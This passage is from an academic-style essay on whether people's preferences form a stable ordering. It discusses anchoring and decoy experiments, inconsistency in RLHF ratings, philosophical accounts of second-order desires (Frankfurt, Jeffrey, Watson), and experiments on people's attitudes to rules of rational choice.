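The best-known case in which the values people put on products shift but their order stays steady comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might actually have to buy something.

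Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one. The arbitrary number, known as an anchor, changed how much they would pay but not which product they thought was better.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. When someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, her range allows either answer, but she has to choose one, and says yes. From then on, she is committed to valuing both wines at $25 or more, and the better one more highly. Her later answers will be transitive because she remembers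 the first one.

This is one of the better arguments for the statistical view, because it explains how choices can satisfy the axioms without a prior ranking behind them. But it explains only part of the order. The student already thought one wine was better than the other, regardless of the anchor. The anchor changed where money fell in her ranking. That matters to anyone who wants her utility function, because changing the anchor can reverse her choice between the keyboard and $30.

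The size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the procedure in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer and a slightly different set of products. In the original experiment, the correlations between anchor and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the repeat, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 among 79 students who stated selling prices, and were all close to zero among 78 others who stated buying prices. Students with numbers below 20 offered $30.70 for a keyboard, while those with numbers of 80 or more offered $28.31. The researchers found no effect on the prices of lotteries either.

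In another of their experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered doing it for 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents wanted 40 cents. Maniadis and colleagues later found a much smaller effect in a replication, but according to a calculation on the statistics blog Data Colada, the replication was too imprecise to tell a sizeable effect from none.

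Reviews of many experiments suggest that anchoring is real but that random numbers produce it only weakly. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes, many from factual estimates as well as prices. It reports a large overall effect of 0.825 standard deviations, but links random anchors and financial incentives to smaller effects or none. A meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices, which Maniadis worked on, also found larger effects for anchors that weren't random, though incentives made no clear difference. Anchors that aren't random are harder to interpret, because a shopper may reasonably treat a suggested price as a clue to quality. A number that people know to be meaningless probably doesn't typically change what they will pay threefold.

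### Adding an option nobody wants

Context also includes the other options on offer. Suppose Mara is choosing between a sweet orange for $2 and a plainer apple for $1. The shopkeeper adds a bruised orange, also for $2. It is clearly worse than the sweet orange but not clearly worse than the apple, which is cheaper but less sweet. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) that adding a decoy like this makes people more likely to choose the option that is clearly better than the decoy, in this case the sweet orange. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

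The decoy effect is a bigger problem for orderings than a cycle of majority choices is. Any ordering that puts the sweet orange first among the three fruits also puts it first when the bruised one, the decoy, is absent. So if Mara's choices came from a fixed mixture of orderings, adding the decoy could not make her choose the sweet orange more often. A rise from 50% to 60% would rule out every such mixture, along with any random utility model in which the decoy does not change the other fruits' utilities.

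But the decoy effect seems to depend heavily on how experimenters present the options. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when numbers described the products, and rarely when people saw pictures of the products or tasted them. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people have to notice that the decoy is worse, and that firm existing preferences weaken the effect. If they are right, decoy experiments are most informative about choices between things people haven't made up their minds about.

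### Ratings that people don't repeat

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these ratings don't express preferences. It sorts ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences.

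Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone had rated exactly the same message and answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

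These proportions cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of the content, including their assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting. But people in PRISM typically rated several chatbots' opening replies side by side, so the same greeting could deserve a low score next to a warmer reply and a high score next to a rude one. The inconsistent ratings of the greeting may therefore reflect context, and may be reasonable.

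A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be for a chatbot to meet various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered different only in wording. In 71% of cases, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and one person scored one version 100 and the other 0.

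If wording alone affected people's scores, we would expect it to shift most of them in the same direction. That may have happened with the reactor pair, where the averages were 80 and 65. But for a pair of requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, while the averages were 48 and 49. These people may have had no firm view, or may have read the requests differently.

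Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. To measure consistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Nobody rated the same request twice for this measure. A person who carefully distinguished minor intrusions on privacy from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent.

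The researchers then simulated majority votes among five people. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 requests when voters came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the published figure seems to add the two counts together (28 out of 150 is 18.7%). Filtering out the less consistent half would then change about 11% of verdicts. That share still needs to be compared with the share that changes when a random half of the raters votes, because some close verdicts would change with any random half.

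The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half would make the verdicts stricter and perhaps less noisy. Most people's scores varied less within a theme than across random sets, which suggests they responded to the content in a fairly organised way.

### What stays the same

Preferences about risk are a good place to look for stability, because so many of the experiments on inconsistency use gambles. For *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Participants reported how willing they were to take risks and how often they did risky things such as smoking, and they also made choices in games and gambles. The self-reports shared a general factor, which was highly stable among 109 people retested six months later.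 However, choices in the games and gambles correlated only weakly with the self-reports.

A much larger review supports both parts of this result. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from more than half a million people. Self-reports were generally more stable over time than behaviour in experimental tasks, but different measures agreed so little that the researchers questioned whether the measures were all measuring the same thing.

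A structural reading is that people have a lasting attitude to risk, which a few artificial gambles detect poorly. But self-reports might also be stable because people remember how they usually describe themselves. The stability scores also compare people with one another, so they would not change if everyone became equally cautious when hungry, since the boldest person would still be the boldest.

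Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest a way to reconcile the stable and unstable findings. They describe preferences as layered, with passing wants, practical goals, longer commitments and broad values. Hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risks, but people often keep a goal while switching between ways of achieving it. The research they review also suggests that making a choice changes a preference mostly when the preference was already weak. This would explain why people's answers about wetlands and unfamiliar gambles change so easily. It also leaves room for a weaker but sensible version of the structural view, in which Mara could care about her health for years even if the amount she would pay for a keyboard changed within an afternoon.

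### Prediction without a ranking

Predicting someone's choices well doesn't require an ordering. If Mara usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, a computer program can still predict her choices accurately, even though no utility function represents them.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues looked for patterns of this more general kind. They collected people's choices on thousands of pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict them. Some networks had to value each gamble independently. Others could let a gamble's value depend on the one it was paired with, and these predicted better with enough data. The influence of the other option is therefore regular enough to learn. But the networks predicted proportions across many people, and a group can produce a majority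 cycle even if each member has a transitive ranking, so the result doesn't show that any one person lacks an ordering.

Marcel Binz and colleagues studied choices beyond gambles in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. Critics doubt that it does this by thinking as people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the original instructions with an instruction to pick a particular option, and found that Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task. It may have relied on clues in the text that had little to do with the task.

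Models like these support the more modest part of the statistical view, that patterns in choices can be useful whatever shape they take. But we can't tell from them whether people have lasting evaluations, because a person who weighed everything carefully and a person who followed habits could be equally predictable.

### Writing the context into the options

Many of these inconsistencies vanish if we describe the options in more detail, just as Mara's taste in fruit becomes consistent once each option includes the day of the week. We could treat "the long shot, when choosing" and "the long shot, when naming a price" as different options, and do the same with "the sweet orange beside a bruised one" and "the sweet orange alone".

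Without some limit on how finely we describe options, we can make any sequence of choices look consistent. Suppose Mara tosses a coin for her fruit every morning for a year. If we describe each fruit by its date, then "apple on 3 March" and "apple on 4 March" are different options. We give the number 1 to every fruit she took and 0 to every fruit she left. All her choices maximise this utility function, and they can't form a cycle because no option comes up twice. But we could have built such a function for any other sequence of choices, and it doesn't predict what she will choose tomorrow.

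Dennett's test for real patterns sets one limit on these conditions, since it rules out any that add more to a description of someone's choices than they save. It allows a condition such as "on weekends" but not one that names particular dates. It also allows the distinction between choosing and pricing, which is a single condition, and Loomes and Pogrebna found that people behave quite regularly within each task. A short list of conditions can therefore make someone's choices fit an ordering without showing that the ordering reflects things she cares about.

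A person with the average stated values from that experiment, £18.32 for the long shot and £8.87 for the safer bet, would lose money if she preferred the safer bet when choosing and acted on all her answers. Starting with the long shot, she would swap it for the safer bet, sell that for £8.87, and buy the long shot back for £18.32. She would then have the bet she started with and £9.45 less. Adding the type of question to the description of each bet would make her preferences consistent on paper, but she would still lose the same amount. According to Slovic, some participants in the early experiments kept to their answers and lost money this way.

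The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), which is that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out treating outcomes as different because of the type of question, since a bet pays the same whichever question someone answers about it. It probably allows treating them as different on weekends, if Mara enjoys variety or has more time to peel an orange. But applying this limit requires deciding which preferences are rational, and people who disagree about that will find different orderings in the same choices.

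We could let Mara decide which conditions belong in the description, including those she stood by once she saw how they affected her choices. She would probably be happy to keep eating oranges at weekends after noticing the habit, but annoyed to learn that a random number had affected what she paid for a keyboard. This approach avoids imposing someone else's standard, but it makes the order in her preferences depend on her attitudes towards them, and it works only if those attitudes are steadier than her choices.

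## What a preference about preferences is

Mara can judge her preferences by her attitudes towards them only if those attitudes differ in some way from the preferences. On Worley's third premise, they hardly differ. Worley defines a meta-preference as a probability distribution over preferences, so an observer could find out what Mara wants to want by counting how often she wants each thing. Philosophers and economists proposed several other definitions in the 1970s, and each includes something that this count leaves out.

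### Wanting to want

The best-known definition comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson 1982). Frankfurt starts with sentences of the form "A wants to X". Such a sentence describes a first-order desire if X is an action, such as smoking, and a second-order desire if X is itself wanting something.

People can want to want something in two different ways. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He wants to have the craving but not to take the drug, and he might even make sure beforehand that he can't get any. Mara wants her desire to leave the packet alone to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person to act her "will". He calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a "second-order volition". Mara must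 already have the desire she wants to be moved by, whereas the doctor need not yet want the drug at all.

A wanton, in Frankfurt's terms, has desires but no second-order volitions. It may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and give in to it every time. One hates being addicted and tries everything to overcome it. Another is a wanton. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. All three could have identical records of when they took the drug.

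### Ranking the rankings

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote about a smoker very like Mara in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of such a case. Write S for smoking, A for abstaining and ≻ for "is preferred to". Then Jeffrey's smoker has two preferences:

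S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

The second line means that she would prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. Jeffrey could write this because he treated "she prefers smoking to abstaining" as a sentence that can appear on either side of another preference.

There is an argument that nobody rational could be like this. Suppose Mara cares about a preference only for what it leads her to do. Preferring to smoke leads her to smoke, while preferring to abstain would lead her to abstain, which she ranks lower. So she should be glad that she prefers smoking. The argument fails if she cares about something besides the resulting behaviour, such as how unpleasant cravings are, or if she wants a cigarette today but wants to be a non-smoker next year. It also fails if "she prefers smoking" means only that her desire to smoke is stronger, not that she thinks smoking is better. But Hausman's definition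 rules out this last reading, because a preference in his sense already takes into account everything she has against smoking.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen was interested instead in commitment, as when people act on principle to their own disadvantage. He argued that a single ranking of options could not represent it. John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen objected that this gives people no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed ranking the rankings themselves, and called the result a metaranking.

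Suppose Mara can smoke as usual, cut down or quit. She can rank these options in six ways without ties, and a complete metaranking puts all six rankings in order of preference. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, and those 24 rankings can be ordered in about 6 × 10²³ ways. Nobody has a complete metaranking of many options, so a realistic metaranking would compare only a few rankings, such as the one Mara has and the one she would most like to have.

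The mixture model assigns each of the six rankings a probability of governing her next choice, whereas a metaranking orders them by how much she approves of them. The ranking that governs most of her choices could therefore come last in the metaranking.

Ji also describes a proposal by the philosopher Halldén, who derived preferences about preferences from an ordinary utility function. A patient needs brain surgery that will leave him indifferent either between water and petrol or between orange juice and grape juice. He would rather keep his preference for water over petrol, because the difference in value is larger:

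*v*(water) − *v*(petrol) > *v*(orange juice) − *v*(grape juice).

This puts preferences in order of importance without needing a second layer of attitudes. But as Ji points out, it assumes that the patient's existing preferences are the ones he thinks he should have. It therefore can't represent Mara, who wants to reverse one of hers.

### Counting Mara's decisions

Suppose an observer records 100 occasions when Mara could smoke, and she smokes on 90 of them. On ten other occasions, someone offers her a place on a course for people who want to quit, and she signs up eight times.

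If each choice about smoking reveals a preference, the distribution over her preferences gives 0.9 to smoking and 0.1 to abstaining. If that distribution were her meta-preference, she would favour wanting cigarettes by nine to one. But a contented smoker could have the same distribution, because it shows how often each preference occurs, not which one a smoker welcomes.

If her decisions about the course are added to the same count, 92 of the 110 decisions favour smoking and 18 go against it, so quitting has a share of about 16%. The 80% sign-up rate shows up only if the observer counts the course decisions separately, on the grounds that they are about her smoking. A defender of the statistical view therefore has to look for meta-preferences in the decisions about decisions that Worley mentions.

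Ji's model gives another reason to look there. It scores the act of choosing *x* from a set of options *A* as

*V*(*x*, *A*) = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(*A*)),

where *v* represents the preferences the person thinks she ought to have, and *r*(*A*) is the option in the set that she uses as a standard of comparison. In its basic form, the model ignores how much she cares about the outcome. Let *v* be 1 for abstaining and 0 for smoking. If Mara compares herself with someone who smokes, refusing an available cigarette scores 1, while having no cigarettes to refuse scores 0. She would rather keep a packet in the house and resist it. If she compares herself with someone who abstains, refusing scores 0, smoking scores −1, and having no cigarettes still scores 0. She would then lock the packet away if there were any chance of giving in.

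As long as the options stay the same, *v*(*r*(*A*)) is a constant, and subtracting it doesn't change how the choices rank. Ji concludes that in a fixed situation a second-order preference looks just like a first-order one. Someone who watches Mara only when a packet is in front of her can't tell whether she has any preference about her preferences. The evidence would have to come from how she changes her own options, for example by locking the packet away or signing up for a course.

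Even then, signing up may not reveal a preference about her preferences. Ji reports that the philosopher Alfred Mele argued that someone who resists a piece of cake may only be weighing one first-order desire against another. Mara might likewise join the course because she wants healthy lungs, without minding the craving itself. We could separate the two motives by imagining that she is offered a harmless cigarette that completely satisfies the craving. If she cared only about her health, she would lose interest in the course, but if she would still rather not have the craving, she has a preference about her preferences.

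The best reply for the statistical view is that signing up is also a momentary choice that depends on its context. Suppose that Mara received eight of the ten offers in a doctor's surgery, just after the doctor had listened to her chest, and accepted them all, but refused the other two, which she received in a pub. She would presumably have accepted five if the offers had been divided equally between the two places, and only two if eight had come in the pub. On this reading, her wish to quit depends on being in a surgery, just as her craving depends partly on being in a pub.

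Asking her what she really wants would add one more choice made in a particular setting. *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection* raises a related problem about evidence. Behaviour can fit several descriptions of a person's mind, as in Dennett's case of the two observers, and psychologists have found that people have poor access to their own mental processes. The thesis suggests counting only second-order states that a person reaches by conscious critical reflection, and expects people to report those accurately. That may make the reports more reliable, but they would still depend on context, because people also reflect in particular places and moods.

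The reply is strong against anyone who treats the figure of eight out of ten as a direct measure of Mara's deeper self. But her smoking rate also depends on where the observer watches her, so neither figure represents her better than the other. The structural view could gain support if one pattern affected the other. Suppose she smokes at 90 of every 100 opportunities before joining the course and at 60 afterwards, and the rate falls in the pub too. Then a decision she made in the surgery has changed what she does elsewhere. If signing up never made any difference, it would be fair to call it a habit of agreeing with doctors.

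### Why the higher desire should count for more

Even if Mara does have a stable desire not to want cigarettes, it doesn't follow that this desire should override her craving. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pointed out that second-order volitions are desires too, and that adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevailed. If a desire needs the support of a higher one to count as truly hers, the higher one seems to need the same support, and so on without end.

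Frankfurt had seen the danger of a regress. In 1971 he answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves her no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. He also thought it undermined Frankfurt's argument. If a decisive commitment is enough to settle the question, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action, such as not smoking, and the higher-order desire would add little.

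According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt later required that a person also be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no urge to change it. Being satisfied in this sense doesn't require a further desire above it. Scanlon describes a similar shift in Frankfurt's work, towards which higher-order attitudes a person wholeheartedly identifies with. The satisfaction requirement is a better answer to the regress, but it still leaves the desire's authority in doubt, because a person could lack any urge to change it through exhaustion or long habit.

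Watson's own account begins with the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that determine her judgements about what to do, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. She is free to the extent that the two systems agree. On this account, Mara usually starts by asking whether to smoke, rather than which of her desires she wants to be moved by. She judges that it would be better not to smoke, and therefore wants not to be moved by the craving.

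If Watson is right, the structural view needs only a difference between what Mara judges worth doing and what moves her, not higher and lower levels of desire. But Watson admits that this difference isn't easy to draw in terms of behaviour, and he calls the idea that most people have coherent life-plans "something of a fiction". He also recognises that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement. During a craving, Mara may sincerely think that a cigarette would be worthwhile, although she thinks otherwise before and afterwards.

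Watson therefore identifies a person's values with the ends and principles she would put forward in a cool moment, when she isn't deceiving herself. A defender of the statistical view can ask why cool moments should count for more. One answer is that in the cool moment Mara regrets what she thought during the craving and tries to guard against thinking it again. This answer would fail if, during cravings, she regretted her cool thoughts just as much and took equal precautions against her cool moments.

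Reflection also does not guarantee good judgement. In his 1982 introduction, Watson asks whether the thoroughly conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might also act on their second-order volitions. They might be content with wants that someone else designed for them, and Watson concedes that his own account faces the same problem.

Philosophers and economists who accept second-order preferences also disagree about what to do with them. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests using data about them to refine economists' judgements of what makes people better off. In *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, Bruckner (2011) holds that they don't override first-order preferences and matter only for actions that change or maintain those preferences. On his view, Mara's wish is clearly relevant to whether she should join the course. It may also be relevant to whether she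 should smoke today, since each cigarette helps maintain her craving.

### How many levels people have

Frankfurt thought there was no theoretical limit to the number of levels, though common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from going very far. In an online discussion of one of Armstrong's essays, a participant asked why people couldn't settle any inconsistency by appealing to a still higher preference. Another doubted that most people have more than two levels. The first replied that this didn't match their own experience, and someone else said that people whose values conflict often go by feeling and by what others around them think. One participant said people could keep asking "why" through dozens of layers.

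But most answers to "why" don't add a level in Frankfurt's sense. Mara wants to quit to be healthy, and wants to be healthy to see her nieces grow up. These are three first-order desires, each serving the next. A third-order desire would be about her wish not to want cigarettes. For example, she might want to be rid of that wish because she suspects it comes only from her sister's nagging. People do have thoughts like this, but probably not often. In the discussion, the person who had suggested a limit of two levels agreed that chains of reasons can be long, but said the limit applied to meta-preferences that people could put into words and that explained the preferences below them.

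People may not need more levels than that to criticise their own preferences. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in a passage quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, compares the process to repairing a boat at sea. The sailors stand on some planks while they replace others, and they can replace any plank this way. So Mara could use her concern for her nieces to criticise her craving, and on another day use her enjoyment of life to criticise her strictness about health. Stanovich warns that the sailors might be standing on a rotten plank.

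### Plans and policies

The philosopher Michael Bratman tried to explain why some attitudes have more authority than others by looking at how people organise their lives over time. A person who plans settles some questions in advance and doesn't reopen them without a reason. Some of her plans are general policies, and a few of those concern her own motives. Mara might adopt a policy of never treating a craving as a reason to smoke. For Bratman, such policies can represent where a person stands because they help connect her life from one year to the next. A passing wish doesn't do this, even if it is a wish about another desire.

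This is a good answer to the point about surgeries and pubs. Mara may have adopted her policy in a single moment, but she then tells her sister, throws out the ashtrays and arranges to meet friends somewhere other than the pub. Each step makes the next one easier and the policy harder to abandon. Frankfurt (2005) also came to describe people as responding to their own feelings with "supervisory desires, intentions, and interventions".

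Policies can also set priorities between aims. In *Rational Powers in Action IV*, a football fan stops watching a match because his child needs attention. His concern for the child need not feel stronger than his wish to watch, because he also has the higher-order aim of putting his child's welfare before his support for the team, and this aim determines his choice. According to the essay, such priorities usually give people's preferences only local structure. The fan's policy covers the choice between his child and the match, but may not cover a choice between the match and his garden.

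Mara keeps signing up to quit and still smokes at 90% of opportunities, so she may have a recurring good intention rather than a policy. Watson similarly argues that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act on it, we would have reason to doubt that she held it. Stability alone can't be enough to give a policy authority, because people can stick to a policy long after they have stopped seeing any point in it.

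### Meta-preferences with conditions

Armstrong notes that many meta-preferences are conditional. A person may want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. Someone else may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, unless most people around them abandon it.

A conditional meta-preference works like a rule that specifies which preference a person would want to have in which circumstances. Mara may want to be rid of her craving for cigarettes as things are, but to enjoy them without guilt if a doctor ever gives her six months to live. No record of her choices could contain the second half of that rule, so a defender of the statistical view would have to treat it as a tendency.

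We could also remove the conflict between the surgery and the pub by supposing that Mara wants to want to quit only when she is in a surgery. But she would probably say that this condition misdescribes what she wants, and accept the condition about having six months to live.

### Wanting to be consistent

Armstrong concludes that neither a person's behaviour nor a full list of her first-order preferences can show whether she is inconsistent. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose keeps spending time and money to travel in a circle, and has no reason to stop. Armstrong's favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his changes of mood and might remove some of the worst, but he wouldn't want to get rid of them all. On his account, people use their meta-preferences to decide which of their preferences to keep, and only then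 can they call the rest biased or inconsistent.

This is right about many changes of taste but too strong as a general claim. Someone who puts the higher price on a long shot but chooses the safer bet can make a series of trades that leaves her with the bet she started with and less money. If she likes money and got nothing else from the trades, her ordinary desire for money is reason enough to object to the result, even if she has no preference about her preferences.

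Thoma (2017) takes a better position in *Advice for the Steady*. She agrees that losing money in this way is often irrational by the standard of a person's own desires, but denies that the person must therefore have a transitive ranking. Someone with circular preferences could also avoid the loss by refusing a trade at the right moment, then return to those preferences.

A person with transitive rankings can still lose money if her ranking changes. In Thoma's example, a tenant choosing between three flats first ranks C above B and B above A. She turns down A for B, and then B for C. When the agency offers her A again for a $25 fee, her ranking has changed and she prefers A even with the fee, so she pays for a flat she could have had for nothing. Each ranking was transitive, and each was a reasonable way of balancing the features she cares about. To avoid such losses without watching for them,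 she needs a ranking that is both transitive and stable.

Thoma argues that a person has reason to adopt such a ranking if she wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across settings. Where her other desires allow several rankings, this desire favours the one she already has. Thoma doesn't classify this desire as a second-order attitude, because on her definition a disposition to choose isn't a desire. Worley couldn't make the same distinction, because if preferences are patterns in decisions, wanting the pattern to be stable is a preference about preferences.

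In terms of the mixture model, someone with this desire wants all the probability to fall on a single ranking. Mara may want that for cigarettes, with abstaining ranked first, while being happy for her rankings of fruit to vary. In each case her attitude is towards a distribution over her preferences, so it can't be that same distribution, as Worley's third premise requires.

Thoma says that instrumental rationality, which concerns only how well people pursue the ends they have, can't require anyone to want stability, but she thinks the desire for it is neither strange nor uncommon. Researchers can test that by asking people whether they want their choices to follow the axioms and seeing what they do when their choices don't.

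## Whether people's preferences about their preferences are consistent: the evidence

Mara's attitudes towards her choices can organize those choices only if the attitudes are more stable than the choices. A stable attitude should still be there next month and survive a change of wording or setting. It should also affect what she does and fit with her other attitudes towards her choices.

Most of the relevant experiments study choices between gambles rather than cravings. Researchers ask people whether they want their choices to obey rules such as transitivity, then show them where their choices broke those rules. By Worley's definition, wanting to follow such a rule is a preference about preferences.

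### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, people could let it make a choice for them or make the choice themselves, and any of these decisions could determine what they were paid. If someone picked lottery A over B and B over C, and let the transitivity rule make the next choice, she would get A rather than C. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and people knew only that the prizes ranged from $0 to $30, so they had to judge the rule itself rather than a particular gamble.

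Between 82% and 90% of people accepted each rule. Some might have agreed to anything, or wanted to avoid the effort of choosing, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who picks A over B and B over C. Only 5% to 15% of people accepted each of these. Most people could evidently tell the sensible rules from their opposites and wanted the sensible ones to govern their choices.

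Under one of the rules, someone who picks A over B once will always pick A over B. This rule is close to the desire for stability that Thoma describes, and 85% of people accepted it. That is surprising because most students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment varied their answers to a repeated question, usually on purpose. People may like consistency as a general policy but still want to hedge when a particular choice is hard.

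Everyone then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt people into breaking the rules. People who had wanted to follow a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't wanted to follow it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wanting to follow a rule therefore had no visible effect on whether people followed it, which is a problem for the structural view that meta-preferences guide choices. However, the choices came in random order, so people who broke transitivity across three scattered questions may have failed to correct the mistake because they didn't notice it.

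### When people see the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. People could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave everything alone. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and left both unchanged in 37%. These percentages differed greatly between rules.

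| Rule | Conflicts | Kept both | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way every time | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Don't switch between two options because a third is removed | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence: ignore a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence: keep the same preference when each lottery is mixed with a third | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
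| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chances of every prize | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All the opposite rules together | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

Dominance was the most popular rule when stated in general terms, yet people were least willing to change their choices to follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that the three rules with the fewest revisions all involve mixing lotteries, which may have made it hard for people to see how their choices broke the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing a third option. They agree that people say they want to follow the rules. But that rule and transitivity were the only ones for which they found good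 evidence that people see their violations as mistakes. They also suspect that the other rules are too complicated for people to recognise a violation.

The difference matters here because an ordering requires transitivity but not independence. Economists need independence to measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another from her choices between gambles. If Bayle and colleagues are right, people correct themselves most reliably on the conditions a simple ranking must meet. The evidence that they want their choices to satisfy the rest of the standard theory is much weaker.

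Some of the people who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it were probably tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts alone the first time they faced one for a given rule, and 65% the last time. Others may have regarded the rule as a sound policy that allows exceptions. Someone can want to keep her promises and be glad that she broke one to take a neighbour to hospital. But people who saw the rule that way accept a more complicated rule than the one they selected, and the experiment doesn't show what it is.

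### Whether people are only obeying

A person may change an answer because it now looks wrong to her, or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. The absurd, opposite rules help to separate these motives. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted by changing one or the other, they changed their choices 79% of the time if the rule was sensible and 36% of the time if it was absurd. Obedience or confusion therefore seems to account for a fair number of revisions, but not most of them.

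That comparison is much less favourable in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, which focused on independence and its opposite. Considering the rules in the abstract, 75% wanted independence and 25% wanted its opposite. But whichever rule people had broken, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases. Similar proportions dropped the rule they had broken, 24% for independence and 22% for its opposite. The revisions are therefore no evidence of whether people approve of independence, since people were just as willing to revise in favour of its opposite.

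The online participants also answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer, as a test of how carefully they reflect. When people with below-average scores broke independence, they changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. If careful thought led people back to the rule, we would expect higher scorers to favor changing their choices more than lower scorers did. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that lower scorers may have had a stronger preference for the rule, because people who changed their choices started to respond sooner than people who dropped the rule (after 28 seconds versus 41). But people who were simply deferring to the rule would also respond quickly.

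### The same rules in different company

Critics of this method have argued that sensible rules look better when shown alongside absurd ones. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the absurd rules and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They tested 237 people, mainly students, in Bonn. They chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, and listed what each option would pay for each number the computer might draw, from 1 to 100.

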